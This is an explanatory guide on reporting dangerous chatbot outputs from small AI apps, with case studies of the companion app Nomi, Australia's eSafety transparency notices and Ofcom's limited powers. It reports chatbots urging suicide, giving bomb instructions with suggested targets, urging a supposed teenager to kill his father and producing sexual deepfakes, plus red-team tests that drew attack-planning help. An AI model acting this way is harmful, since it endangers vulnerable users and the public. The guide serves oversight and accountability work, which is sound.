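# Reporting dangerous outputs from small AI apps: which authorities can act

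## What an output report is and who can receive it

An output report is evidence that an AI product gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks. Suppose a user of a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, finds that it will explain how to build a bomb. Five people run the company, and its website lists only a support address. The user writes to it, hears nothing, and two weeks later gets the same explanation from the app. The user has screenshots, but it isn't obvious where else to send them.

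Companies of about that size do serve the public. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which enforces the country's online-safety law, asked four companion services how they had protected children between July and September 2025. One of the four, Nomi, had seven staff, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, and neither Nomi nor its competitor Chub AI had anyone dedicated to safety or moderation. A small provider is a company like this, with a few people or a few dozen, that offers a chatbot to the public, usually on models that others made. Because it depends on those models, people outside the company can sometimes also stop the answers in the user's screenshots.

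### Output reports and threat reports

The police are probably the wrong choice for reporting the bomb instructions, though many people would think of them first. Police investigate people, and a threat report, meaning evidence that a particular person may be planning harm, gives them someone to identify and talk to. The screenshots only show that a product produces dangerous output for everyone.

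In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN gathered a large batch of output evidence by posing as users planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the ten chatbots they tested gave "actionable assistance" roughly 75 percent of the time. Because the planners were invented, police would have had no suspect to look for, but several of the companies clearly had problems to fix.

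When someone is really planning harm, dealing with that person comes before fixing the app. A repair doesn't stop someone who already has the instructions, and explaining the flaw to a regulator wastes time. The two kinds of report also rely on different evidence. Anyone can check an output report by putting the same question to the same app, even a week later, though answers vary and it may take a few tries. A threat report concerns one person and one conversation. It goes out of date, and it holds private information about someone who may be innocent, such as a novelist researching a crime.

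One conversation can reveal both a person in danger and a dangerous product. If a parent discovers that a chatbot has been describing suicide methods to their child, the child needs help that day, and the complaint about the product can wait until the child is safe. Testers can also be mistaken for people planning an attack, because a request for bomb instructions looks the same in a provider's logs whoever sends it. An output report should therefore open by stating that its sender has no such plan and knows of nobody who does.

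Researchers sort the same material by a further question, whether harm has already happened. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a paper that presents a shared reporting form for AI problems, define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. (Security specialists tend to say "vulnerability" where safety engineers say "hazard"; the paper defines the two in the same words.)

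So the companion app has a flaw, and the flaw is a hazard. If a user builds the bomb and hurts someone, that is an incident. Read literally, the definition also counts an answer that breaks the app's own rules as an incident, because it is a policy violation. But the form includes a question about whether the flaw has caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure, and harm seems the more useful dividing line. The distinction also has legal consequences. Longpre and colleagues note that new rules such as Article 73 of the EU's AI Act are beginning to require reports of incidents, and a bomb recipe that nobody has used may well fall outside such a duty.

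Because the definition of a flaw includes the word "implicit", an answer can be a flaw even if the app's terms don't specifically prohibit it. For example, eSafety found that Chub AI's terms of service did not specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm or suicide, but an answer that encouraged either would still have been a flaw.

### The chain behind a small app

The five people wrote the companion's personality and perhaps little else. A model supplier may run the model that produces the sentences, or the company may use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. A hosting company rents out the servers, an app store delivers the app to phones, and a payment firm collects the subscriptions. The user can only delete the app. Every company in this chain can switch something off, though most can switch off less than one would hope.

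The app company has the most control. It can rewrite the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, block certain questions, screen the answers, change to another model or close the service. eSafety holds that providers who use somebody else's model still have the ability and the responsibility to filter its inputs and outputs.

A model supplier that runs the model on its own computers can cut the app off. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using its services to develop weapons or to promote or facilitate suicide and self-harm. Its May 2025 contract with business customers makes the app company responsible for what users do through the app, and lets OpenAI suspend a customer that breaks its policies, without prior notice where reasonably necessary. OpenAI suspended at least one small company, the maker of an AI teddy bear called Kumma,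 in November 2025 after a consumer group's report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). However, a suspended company still has its app and is free to look for another model.

If that other model is open-weight, no supplier can switch it off, but there is still somewhere to send a report. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its Llama models lists separate addresses for risky outputs and for violations of the policy. But according to Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Hugging Face and many other companies also host and distribute the models, and an app company that runs a copy on its own machine needs none of them. Meta's only remaining means of control is its licence, which takes lawyers to enforce.

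Modified models make this harder, because developers routinely fine-tune open-weight models (train them further for their own purposes) and publish the results for others to alter again. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, about 90 percent of those it studied, back to 161 originals. Chub AI told eSafety that every model behind its service was a community fine-tune, and that it had trained 56 percent of them further in-house. The original maker of a model altered in this way can reasonably answer that the behaviour came from someone else's training.

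Users cannot tell which of these arrangements an app has. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and the location. A small app may show its users none of the technical details. The four companion services all ran mixtures of models, and they described those mixtures only after a regulator made a legally binding demand. Chai, another of the four, disclosed that an outside partner both hosted one of its models and ran that model's safety mechanisms. That partner would be a very good recipient for a report, but users had no way of knowing that it existed.

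Hosting companies can withdraw computing power, as OctoML did in December 2023 when it stopped generating images for Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models. It ended the relationship days after the news site 404 Media reported that people were using Civitai to make images that could count as child sexual abuse material, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai stayed in business, but in May 2025 it lost its card processor, and users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

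Payment firms can cut off a site's income, though the site may keep answering people who don't pay. Determined operators also find ways around payment firms. The best evidence comes from "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. CBS News reported that some of them send customers' payments through sham shops that pretend to sell flowers or photography lessons. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found many that display familiar card logos and then route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Hosting looks more concentrated. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found Amazon or Cloudflare behind 62 of 85 such sites. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to companion apps, because nudify operators expect to be pursued, while a careless five-person company with an ordinary bank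 account might comply after the first letter from its card processor.

App stores can remove an app from sale, which stops new downloads but leaves any web version running. Google's rules for its Play store cover chatbots, and its examples of forbidden content include material that encourages dangerous activities or self-harm. The rules also require AI apps to let users flag offensive content without leaving the app. Under Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy, though, those flags go to the developer, so the user with the screenshots would only reach the same five people they had already written to.

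### The possible recipients and four tests for them

Several public bodies outside the commercial chain can also receive a report, and each applies its own law to the app. Police deal with crimes and with people in danger. Online-safety regulators, such as Australia's eSafety and Britain's Ofcom, enforce duties on internet services. eSafety can send a transparency notice, which legally requires a service to explain how it meets Australia's safety expectations, and can seek civil penalties if the service ignores it. Data-protection authorities oversee the use of personal information, which companion apps collect in large amounts. Consumer authorities act against unsafe or misleadingly sold products. Data-protection and consumer laws weren't written to deal with bomb instructions, so a report to either authority has to raise the problem indirectly, as a misuse of personal information or as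 an unsafe or misleadingly sold product.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They employ people who can tell a working weapon design from nonsense, but the institutes are not regulators. The last group is clearing houses, which collect reports from many sources and pass them to those who can act. FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues describe, is an early step towards one. It opened in July 2026 as a demonstration, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivers reports to only a few organisations. It does not prepare submissions for regulators.

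Four tests help in choosing among these recipients: legal power (whether the recipient may act on the report), technical capacity (whether it can judge the evidence), leverage (whether it can make the provider comply), and speed (how soon any of this would happen).

For the companion app, no recipient does well on all four. The five people who make it are free to change their product at any time and could have a filter running the same evening, but perhaps none of them can judge a bomb recipe, and their two weeks of silence suggest they need outside pressure. A model supplier gets its power from a contract, has the expertise, and has the strongest leverage available if its servers produce the answers.

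A report can lead to quick action only if somebody reads it, and even serious reports may go unread. In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI, now SpaceXAI, about its own model, with redacted evidence that it had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). A complaint about a small customer's app might not get more attention.

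An online-safety regulator has statutory powers and can impose penalties if its statute covers the app and the type of answer, but it is slow. eSafety sent its notices to the companion services on October 16, 2025, and published its findings the following March. Police can act within an hour to help a person in danger but have little power over a product. A safety institute could judge the recipe better than any of the other recipients but could not order the app to change its answers. A clearing house relies on the powers of the bodies that receive the reports it forwards.

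### What makes an output serious

All of these recipients have more reports than their staff can handle, or soon will, so their response depends heavily on how dangerous the output is. The main factors are how detailed and accurate it is. Any encyclopedia explains in general terms how explosives work, but a complete, working procedure is much more dangerous.

How easily the app gives out the instructions also matters. If one plain question is enough, any user can get them, including a thirteen-year-old. If it took an expert an evening of coaxing, fewer people will. A reporter has to try again to find out which is true, but doing so may break the rules. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" on its services, and its contract requires app companies not to let their users break its policies. Somebody who came across the answer by accident is in a safer position than somebody who then spent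 a week probing.

The next step is to compare the output with what a search engine would return. If the same text is easy to find online, the chatbot has added little, unless it also answered follow-up questions and corrected the user's mistakes, which a web page can't do. The comparison works less well for suicide. Descriptions of methods may be easy to find online, but search engines commonly put a helpline above the results. eSafety found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in users' messages. A companion chatbot that someone has confided in for months also influences them differently from a list of links.

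The same answer is more dangerous in an app used by lonely teenagers than in a tool for accountants. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 8 percent had ever used an AI companion, which would be about 200,000 children nationally. None of the four services had robust age checks during the period eSafety examined.

A lay reporter can say something about most of this, but usually very little about accuracy, because chatbots write wrong instructions as fluently as right ones. Testing a recipe for a bomb or a poison directly means making it, which is illegal and dangerous, and a faulty recipe may be no safer for the person who follows it. Specialists can judge a recipe by reading it, but they don't share a severity scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, AI developers grade such findings themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a problem rated most severe at one company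 might get a very low rating at another. They want developers to publish criteria precise enough for an expert in the field to apply. They also want a clearing house that would have outside specialists check the outputs that look worst.

Until something like that exists, a reporter does best to leave open whether the output is accurate and vouch for what they asked, what the app answered, the date, the app version, and how many tries it took. The dangerous details can stay blacked out until a recipient with the relevant expertise asks to see them.

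## Nomi: reports to a seven-person company and to Australia's regulator

The seven-person company behind the companion app Nomi received three detailed reports about the app's outputs in 2025. Some came directly from the person who had found the problem and others came through a journalist. The company's replies are on record, which is rare for a company of that size. Australia's online-safety regulator questioned the company later that year and learned more about its safeguards than anyone who had sent a report.

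### Three reports to the company

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster in Minnesota, talks to chatbots to find out what they will say. In late January 2025, after five months of conversation, his Nomi companion told him to kill himself and gave him explicit instructions. He had no intention of following them, but he worried about users who might. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025), in MIT Technology Review, reports that he posted screenshots on Nomi's Discord server, where its users chat. A volunteer moderator took them down as too sensitive and suggested a support ticket. In the ticket, Nowatzki asked for a "hard stop" whenever a conversation turned to suicide, or at least the US crisis line number under each answer.

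The support specialist replied that the company did not want "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts" but did care about suicide awareness. Nowatzki wrote back that the bots had no thoughts or feelings and that there was nothing wrong with censoring them. Nobody answered, and he was then locked out of the Discord chat for a week without explanation.

In early February he tried again with a new companion on default settings, in case the absurd storyline he had built around the first one had caused its responses. The new companion recommended methods of suicide within six prompts. He had switched on a feature that lets companions write first, and by the next day the companion had sent him two messages urging him to kill himself.

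A company representative told Guo that "malicious users" might try to get round Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts", and that the company welcomed "white hat reports of all kinds", meaning reports from people who probe a product to help fix it. Nowatzki's ticket seems to have been such a report. Alex Cardinell, the chief executive, did not answer detailed questions about what the company had done in response or whether Nomi had any safeguards. Users had been describing their companions' talk of suicide on the Discord server since at least 2023, so the subject can't have been new to the company.

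The second report began when a member of the public emailed Raffaele Ciriello, who had been researching AI companions for years, with extensive documentation of harmful answers from Nomi. Ciriello then tested the app's free tier himself, in a conversation that lasted less than 90 minutes. He describes the result in The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025). The chatbot gave him detailed instructions for suicide. When he said he wanted to take others with him, it explained how to build a bomb and suggested crowded places in Sydney.

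This time the company disputed the report itself. It said in a statement that all major language models "can be easily jailbroken" and concluded that Ciriello had tried to "manipulate or gaslight" the model in bad faith. It drew that conclusion because it had asked for evidence to investigate and been refused. According to an editor's note in The Conversation, the editors had sent Nomi a detailed summary but held back the full transcript to protect Ciriello's confidentiality and limit legal liability.

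Nomi had a point, since a developer can do much more with the exact words of a conversation than with a summary, but that doesn't excuse the rest of its statement. The editors' fear of liability was probably reasonable too. Ciriello's test had also produced descriptions of the sexual abuse of a child. According to eSafety's definitions, Australian law counts such text as child sexual abuse material even when it is AI-generated, so emailing the whole transcript to a company might have been an offence. Nomi later told eSafety that it used its users' conversations to fine-tune its models, so it evidently stores them. If Ciriello had been willing to identify the account, its name and a time would presumably have let Nomi's staff find the conversation on their own servers, without anyone sending the transcript.

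Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional in the state of Victoria, posed as a 15-year-old to find out what protection Nomi offered children. The chatbot urged him to murder his father, told him how to do it, and sent him sexual messages even though he had told it he was 15. He recorded the screen and took the video to hack, the current affairs programme of the youth radio station triple j. Nomi's management did not respond to the programme's request for comment, according to ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025).

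Nomi had responded to an earlier investigation by hack, in which young Australians said chatbots had sexually harassed them or encouraged them to take their own lives. The company said it had recently improved its core AI. Cardinell added that a great many people credited Nomi with getting them through trauma, discrimination or poor mental health. Nomi's statement to The Conversation contains almost the same sentence.

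McCarthy's test would also have looked like an emergency to any staff member reading the conversation, because he told the chatbot that the situation was real and that his father was asleep upstairs. The staff member would have had grounds to report a teenager as a threat and to call the police. ABC does not mention anyone from the company intervening.

None of the three articles mentions a report to an authority. Nowatzki went to the company and then to a journalist, the anonymous emailer went to a researcher, and McCarthy went to a radio programme. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also names media outlets as the recipients of the screenshots and transcripts in its entry *Nomi Chatbots Reportedly Encouraged Suicide, Sexual Violence, Terrorism, and Hate Speech*. Ciriello mentioned eSafety in his article, but only to say that the regulator had vowed to punish such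 companies and had not yet acted against any AI companion.

A user who looked Nomi up on the regulator's website would have found little more help. eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, an entry in its guide to popular apps, notes that the service allows conversations with sexual and violent themes, but its key safety links, including the one for complaints, all lead to Nomi's own pages.

### What the transparency notices found

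eSafety did write to Nomi six months after Ciriello's article. Its transparency notices of October 16, 2025 went to Nomi, Chai, Chub AI and the much larger Character.AI. Whether the press reports had anything to do with it is unclear. eSafety describes the four as among the most popular companion services with Australian children, and adds that sending a notice did not in itself indicate how concerned it was about a service.

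In the notices, the regulator asked each service how many people worked on safety, how many user reports it had confirmed, and whether it did any red-teaming (attacking its own product to find weaknesses). The user report counts are worldwide.

| | Nomi | Chub AI | Chai | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for safety | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 37 |
| Confirmed reports: child sexual abuse material | 2 | 47 | 8 | 1,527 |
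| Confirmed reports: self-harm | 2 | no rule against it | 28 | 642 |
| Confirmed reports: pornography | 0 | no rule against it | 504 | 3,164 |
| Red-teaming | some models | some models | all models | all models |

The staff numbers slightly overstate safety staffing at the two larger companies, Chai and Character.AI. Chai's 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40 percent of their time on safety. Character.AI's 37 included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, and eSafety considered even that number limited for a service with so many users. Nomi said that its seven people spent time on safety, but that it was no single person's job.

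Nomi's four confirmed reports may understate how much went wrong, because each service counted only the reports it had confirmed as breaches of its own terms. Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit using the service for instruction in self-harm or suicide, so a ticket like Nowatzki's might not have been counted. All 47 of Chub AI's reports came from trusted flaggers, organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content, and all concerned drawings.

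The notices also revealed what Cardinell had not told Guo. Nomi had some safeguards, but they had large gaps. It did not check users' messages for self-harm on half of its models, including the proprietary one. For the models' answers, eSafety published contradictory figures: 17 percent of Nomi's models had no check for self-harm according to its text, but 83 percent according to its description of the accompanying chart. Chub AI checked no answers and relied instead on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

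The company suspended Nomi users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to get the app to produce child sexual abuse material. eSafety did not consider this penalty appropriate for unlawful material. Nowatzki had also lost access to the Discord chat for seven days after reporting a problem.

Three of the four services announced changes. Chai began redirecting messages linked to certain harms, improved its system for user reports, and by March 2026 had stopped offering free access in Australia. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and ended open-ended chat for those under 18. Nomi told eSafety that it had improved or planned to improve its age checks and its detection of self-harm and child sexual abuse material. It also gave every companion a hidden, permanent instruction to reject the sexual abuse of children and the encouragement of self-harm.

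Nowatzki had asked for something like this in January. The instruction is weaker than the hard stop he wanted, because models don't always follow their instructions, and a separate filter works even when they don't. The change seems to have been easily manageable for a team of seven, but the company made it only after the period eSafety had asked about. The regulator ran no technical tests and did not verify what the companies told it, so its findings can't show whether Nowatzki would still get the same answers.

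### Whether anyone examined the bomb instructions

eSafety's notices dealt with the protection of children and covered three kinds of harmful material: child sexual abuse material, self-harm and pornography. eSafety asked how each service handled such material in its terms, filters, training data and red-teaming. The notices did not cover Ciriello's most alarming evidence, the bomb instructions with suggested targets, and eSafety's published findings never mention bombs, weapons or terrorism. eSafety withheld some details, partly for reasons of public safety, but its list of the subjects it asked about has no gap that could conceal a question about explosives.

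eSafety came closest to addressing violence against others in its survey of children. Four percent of those who had used an AI companion or assistant said that one had suggested it was okay to do something that might upset or hurt someone else. That description is broad enough that it would cover both McCarthy's conversation and a chatbot approving of a rude text message.

Nomi's reported fixes covered the subjects it had been asked about. The company adjusted its instructions to filter out child sexual abuse material, held back models that failed its self-harm tests, and added the hidden instruction on both subjects. It may also have acted on explosives without mentioning it, since nobody had asked. The published record shows at least a partial response to the suicide instructions that Nowatzki reported, but none to the bomb instructions that Ciriello reported.

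This could happen with any regulator that works through questionnaires. A company with seven staff will first fix what the regulator has asked about, and a regulator that has chosen to focus on child safety won't ask about much else. eSafety would have learned of the bomb instructions only through a complaint specifically about them, and none of the three articles reports one.

### What Australian law says about instructions for violence

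Australia treats instructions for violence more strictly than instructions for suicide, so the gap in the questions didn't come from a gap in the law.

The Online Safety Act 2021 sorts harmful material using the national classification scheme for films, publications and computer games. Class 1 is material that Australia's Classification Board has refused to classify, or probably would refuse. The Board must refuse material that promotes, incites or instructs in matters of crime or violence, and material that advocates terrorist acts, which legally includes giving instruction on how to carry one out. Class 2 is mostly material that the scheme would restrict to adults. eSafety generally places instruction for suicide or self-harm in Class 2.

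The industry standard for designated internet services, in force since December 2024, sets duties based on these categories. It divides class 1 in two. Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence material. Class 1B covers other crime and violence material and drug-related material. "Designated internet service" is the Act's catch-all for websites and apps that are neither social media nor messaging services, and the standard includes a category for generative AI services that could produce such material. Providers based anywhere in the world must comply for the part of their service that serves people in Australia.

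The bomb instructions Nomi gave Ciriello would very probably have counted as class 1 material. They might well have been pro-terror material because they came with suggestions of where to attack, while instructions alone would more likely fall under crime and violence. The same goes for the advice McCarthy received on killing his father. Some doubt remains because Australian courts have rarely had to decide how categories made for films apply to a chatbot's answer to one user.

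Suicide instructions fall under a different set of rules, the Age-Restricted Material Codes, most of which took effect on March 9, 2026. These codes protect people under 18 from material that may be lawful for adults to see. They clearly cover a 15-year-old who gets suicide instructions from a companion app, but they probably would not have covered a 46-year-old like Nowatzki, had he lived in Australia. Such instructions are just as dangerous to an adult in despair.

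ABC's 2025 report on McCarthy was only partly right that chatbot companies like Nomi were not subject to specific Australian laws on the harm they might do to users. The codes for age-restricted material were still to come, but the standard on class 1 material was already in force. eSafety confirms that its codes and standards apply to AI companions and other generative AI services.

Among other things, the codes and standards require services to design their products to prevent unlawful content, test them regularly, give users a clear way to report problems, and work with police when necessary. If a company doesn't comply, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million per breach. It has not announced a penalty for any of the four services in its findings, but it says it is now monitoring and enforcing compliance.

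So eSafety had the legal power to act on the bomb instructions from the start. It would help for an Australian with similar screenshots to describe them in the law's terms, as class 1 material that instructs in crime or violence, and to mention the standard for designated internet services. eSafety could easily treat a general complaint about a disturbing chatbot as part of its child-safety questions, which have not so far covered explosives.

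### The case for the notices, and Chub AI's withdrawal

eSafety calls the publication of such findings "a powerful regulatory lever" because it exposes how services really work. The Nomi case supports this to some extent. Guo asked the company about its safeguards and got a paragraph on prosocial motivation. eSafety asked, with the threat of civil penalties for ignoring the notice, and got percentages for each type of filter. It also obtained changes without going to court, and it can use the answers in later enforcement. For a small provider that nobody outside can see into, a compulsory questionnaire may be the only way to find out that it has no safety staff.

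The notice is weak because it only compels a company to answer, and the expectations behind it are not binding. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, a government paper on reforming the law, describes them as "unenforceable", in contrast to the codes and standards. A company could therefore admit to every gap that eSafety found, and the expectations would not force it to fix any of them. It would still risk damage to its reputation, and eSafety might use the admissions to act under the standards.

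A company can also withdraw from a country, as Chub AI did when it blocked Australian users on October 1, 2025, about two weeks before the formal notice. eSafety reports that Chub AI decided to do this while the regulator was engaging with providers about protecting children. The company still had to answer the notice, which covered the months before it left. It told eSafety that it had changed nothing in those months as a result of its red-teaming.

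Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia was a success by eSafety's own standard, because the regulator's job is to protect people in Australia. About 0.4 percent of Australian children, or some 10,000, had used the site at some point, and children there can no longer simply open it. But the product still had no checks on its answers, and people outside Australia could still use it, so the regulator's most drastic result made no difference to a reporter in Canada or Brazil.

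Some users in Australia may still get around the block. Before Chub AI withdrew, it hid some companions from Australian users with the message, "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country. A company that gives this advice is unlikely to try hard to keep Australian users out.

The threat of losing a market is also weaker when the market is small. Australia probably provides only a small part of the income of an app like Chub AI or Nomi, so leaving can be cheaper than hiring a safety team. Nomi stayed and made changes, so small providers don't always leave, but eSafety has less leverage over them than the size of its penalties suggests. The withdrawal would matter more if regulators in larger markets asked the same questions, or if the companies that supply such apps with models and servers acted on the findings.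 Both could start from the answers eSafety has published.

### The Digital Duty of Care Act

On November 25, 2026, the Australian Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which replaces much of this system and requires online services to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs. The government says the law covers AI chatbots, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the American network ABC News. Parliament amended the bill, but the draft the government published in September shows how the duty was meant to work.

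The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would make anyone responsible for an online service ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", a safe online environment in which people in Australia are protected from "seriously harmful material and conduct". This includes material that instructs people to take their own life, encourages a terrorist act, or "provides instruction for the commission of a criminal offence". The same duty would therefore cover both bomb instructions and suicide instructions. It would protect adults as well as children, so someone in Nowatzki's position would no longer depend on rules made for minors.

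The draft's definition of an online service includes an AI provision, which covers services that let users generate material and share it through another online service, such as a social network. If a court read that provision narrowly, it might not cover a standalone chatbot with no way of sharing its answers. But the definition also includes designated internet services, the catch-all category of the present law, so a companion app should come under the duty either way. The law firm Lander & Rogers also read the draft as covering AI content and generation services. The definition also includes app stores and hosting companies, each with a duty for its own service.

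An output report could matter more under this law than it does now. What is reasonably practicable for a provider depends partly on what it knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the harm and ways to reduce it. A provider that has received a dated report with screenshots can hardly claim it didn't know. The draft also requires providers to write a risk assessment at least once a year, covering all reasonably foreseeable risks, and to give it to eSafety within 30 days if asked. If Nomi had been under that duty in 2025, an assessment written after Ciriello's article would have had to address explosives, regardless of the regulator's other interests at the time.

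Cost also counts, so a small provider might argue that it cannot afford much. That argument would be weak against a requirement to add a simple filter, because the likelihood and degree of the harm count too, but stronger against a requirement to hire round-the-clock moderators. An exemption in the Department of Infrastructure's draft could matter more. The minister could exempt services that pose little risk to Australian users or that are "used minimally in Australia", and either condition is enough. Only about 0.3 percent of Australian children have ever used Nomi, so the draft's wording would let a minister exempt apps of its size even if they were dangerous. A minister is unlikely to do this for a notorious companion app, but an obscure one might benefit from an exemption for a whole class of services.

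If a provider fails in its duty, eSafety could issue a formal warning, order specific changes through a "remedial direction", or seek a penalty. The government proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. ABC News reports that the Greens, a minor party whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had it raised to 5 percent of global revenue. However, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), the Act sets fines at A$109 million or up to 5 percent. For a company with seven staff, the fixed sum would be the greater threat, because 5 percent of its revenue might be less than the cost of a lawyer.

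The Greens also obtained a right for users to sue companies directly for damages. This could help a family after a death, but probably not people like Nowatzki, Ciriello and McCarthy, who found dangerous instructions and came to no harm.

Most of this is still some way off. In the September draft, the duty of care begins twelve months after the bill becomes law, which would be around the end of 2027. The existing standards and the expectations under which eSafety sent its notices would then lapse, and a new system of transparency reports would replace them. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, told Parliament that the law opens the way to political censorship and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, ABC News reports. The US ambassador objects that its vague definitions of harm will lead platforms to censor lawful speech. Few people would probably raise that objection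 over bomb instructions, but a chatbot that discusses suicide with an adult is a harder case, since an overcautious company might cut off anyone who brings the subject up.

The fastest of the new powers are already in effect. eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used mainly to generate fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. In the draft, such a notice goes to an app store or a search engine, which has 24 hours to remove the app or the links to it, so eSafety does not need the app maker's cooperation.

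A companion app that gives bomb instructions doesn't qualify, however good the evidence, because fake nudes are not its main purpose. eSafety's older removal powers are also a poor fit because they apply to particular pieces of material. A chatbot writes a new answer for every user, so removing one doesn't stop the next person from asking for another. For dangerous instructions, eSafety still has to rely on the provider, which in Nomi's case is the same seven-person company that received the first three reports. The regulator can act under the present standards and later through a remedial direction.

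## Britain's Ofcom and the chatbots it could not investigate

eSafety could send questions to Nomi because Australian law has a catch-all category for websites and apps. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has no such category. Broadly, it covers user-to-user services (where people can share content with each other), search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, has taken on some 450 people for online safety, its chair told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). They can do nothing about a chatbot that belongs to none of those groups.

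For a while, it was unclear which chatbots the Act covered. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records that in November 2025 the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence about generative AI. A month later Ofcom published a plain guide, *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). Ofcom repeated the guide's main point on February 3, 2026, when it explained why it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, over illegal sexual images.

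### How one feature changes Ofcom's powers

According to Ofcom (2026), the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

If the five-person companion app that explains how to build a bomb is a standalone chatbot of this kind, with no pornography, it meets all three conditions. Ofcom then has no power over it, no matter how detailed the instructions are or how young the user is. Ofcom generally advises anyone who finds something harmful online to report it to the platform, which would send the user with the screenshots back to the five people who run the app.

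Adding a single feature brings the app under the Act, but often leaves the bomb instructions outside it.

| Feature added | What Ofcom can then regulate | Are the bomb instructions covered? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No |
| Users can share answers with each other | Content that users share | Only when a user shares them, and if they are illegal content |
| The chatbot searches several websites | Content that users meet in or through search results | Only if they came from a search, and if they are illegal content |
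| The chatbot can produce pornography | Age checks for the pornography | No |

The Act's duties on illegal content apply to what users share or find by searching, but not to a private answer that involves neither. The same app can therefore be regulated for some answers and not others. Ofcom may have a case if the companion finds instructions for making explosives on the web, but probably not if it writes the same instructions from what its model learned in training. Users can't always tell which has happened.

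The law firm Taylor Wessing agrees in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* that an app becomes a user-to-user service once people can share the chatbot's answers with other users. But it questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content at all.

The rules on pornography give Ofcom the least help with dangerous instructions. An age check would incidentally keep a thirteen-year-old away from the bomb instructions, but an adult would still get them. Ofcom's guide also refers to pornographic "images, video or audio", so a companion chatbot that only writes erotic text might not need even an age check.

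A report of a dangerous output in Britain should therefore describe the app as well as the answer. Ofcom's ability to open a case may depend on whether the app has a share button, group chats or web search, which a user can check in a few minutes.

### X, Grok and Joi.com

In January 2026, people were using Grok's account on the social network X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. X is plainly a user-to-user service, but Grok also exists as a separate service that makes images for one person at a time. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service, even though the images could have been identical to those made on X. It could only examine whether standalone Grok had the age checks that the Online Safety Act requires for pornography, and in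 February it was still considering whether to open an investigation into that.

Britain's data-protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, was able to investigate both X and xAI. It opened its investigation on the same day as Ofcom's statement, covering how the companies developed and deployed Grok and whether they processed personal data lawfully. Data-protection law applied because the images used real people's data, so it would not apply to a bomb recipe, which contains no personal data.

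The X investigation has been slow. Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. On October 14, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. It had discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, but X fixed this at once, so Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. Ofcom had still not reached a provisional decision, though it promises another update before the end of the year in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

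The delay was partly technical. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told the MPs that until the investigation began, Ofcom did not know how Grok had undressed people in pictures. X had announced new measures by early February, long before any ruling. The public outcry, or the investigation itself, probably did more to prompt these measures than the prospect of a fine.

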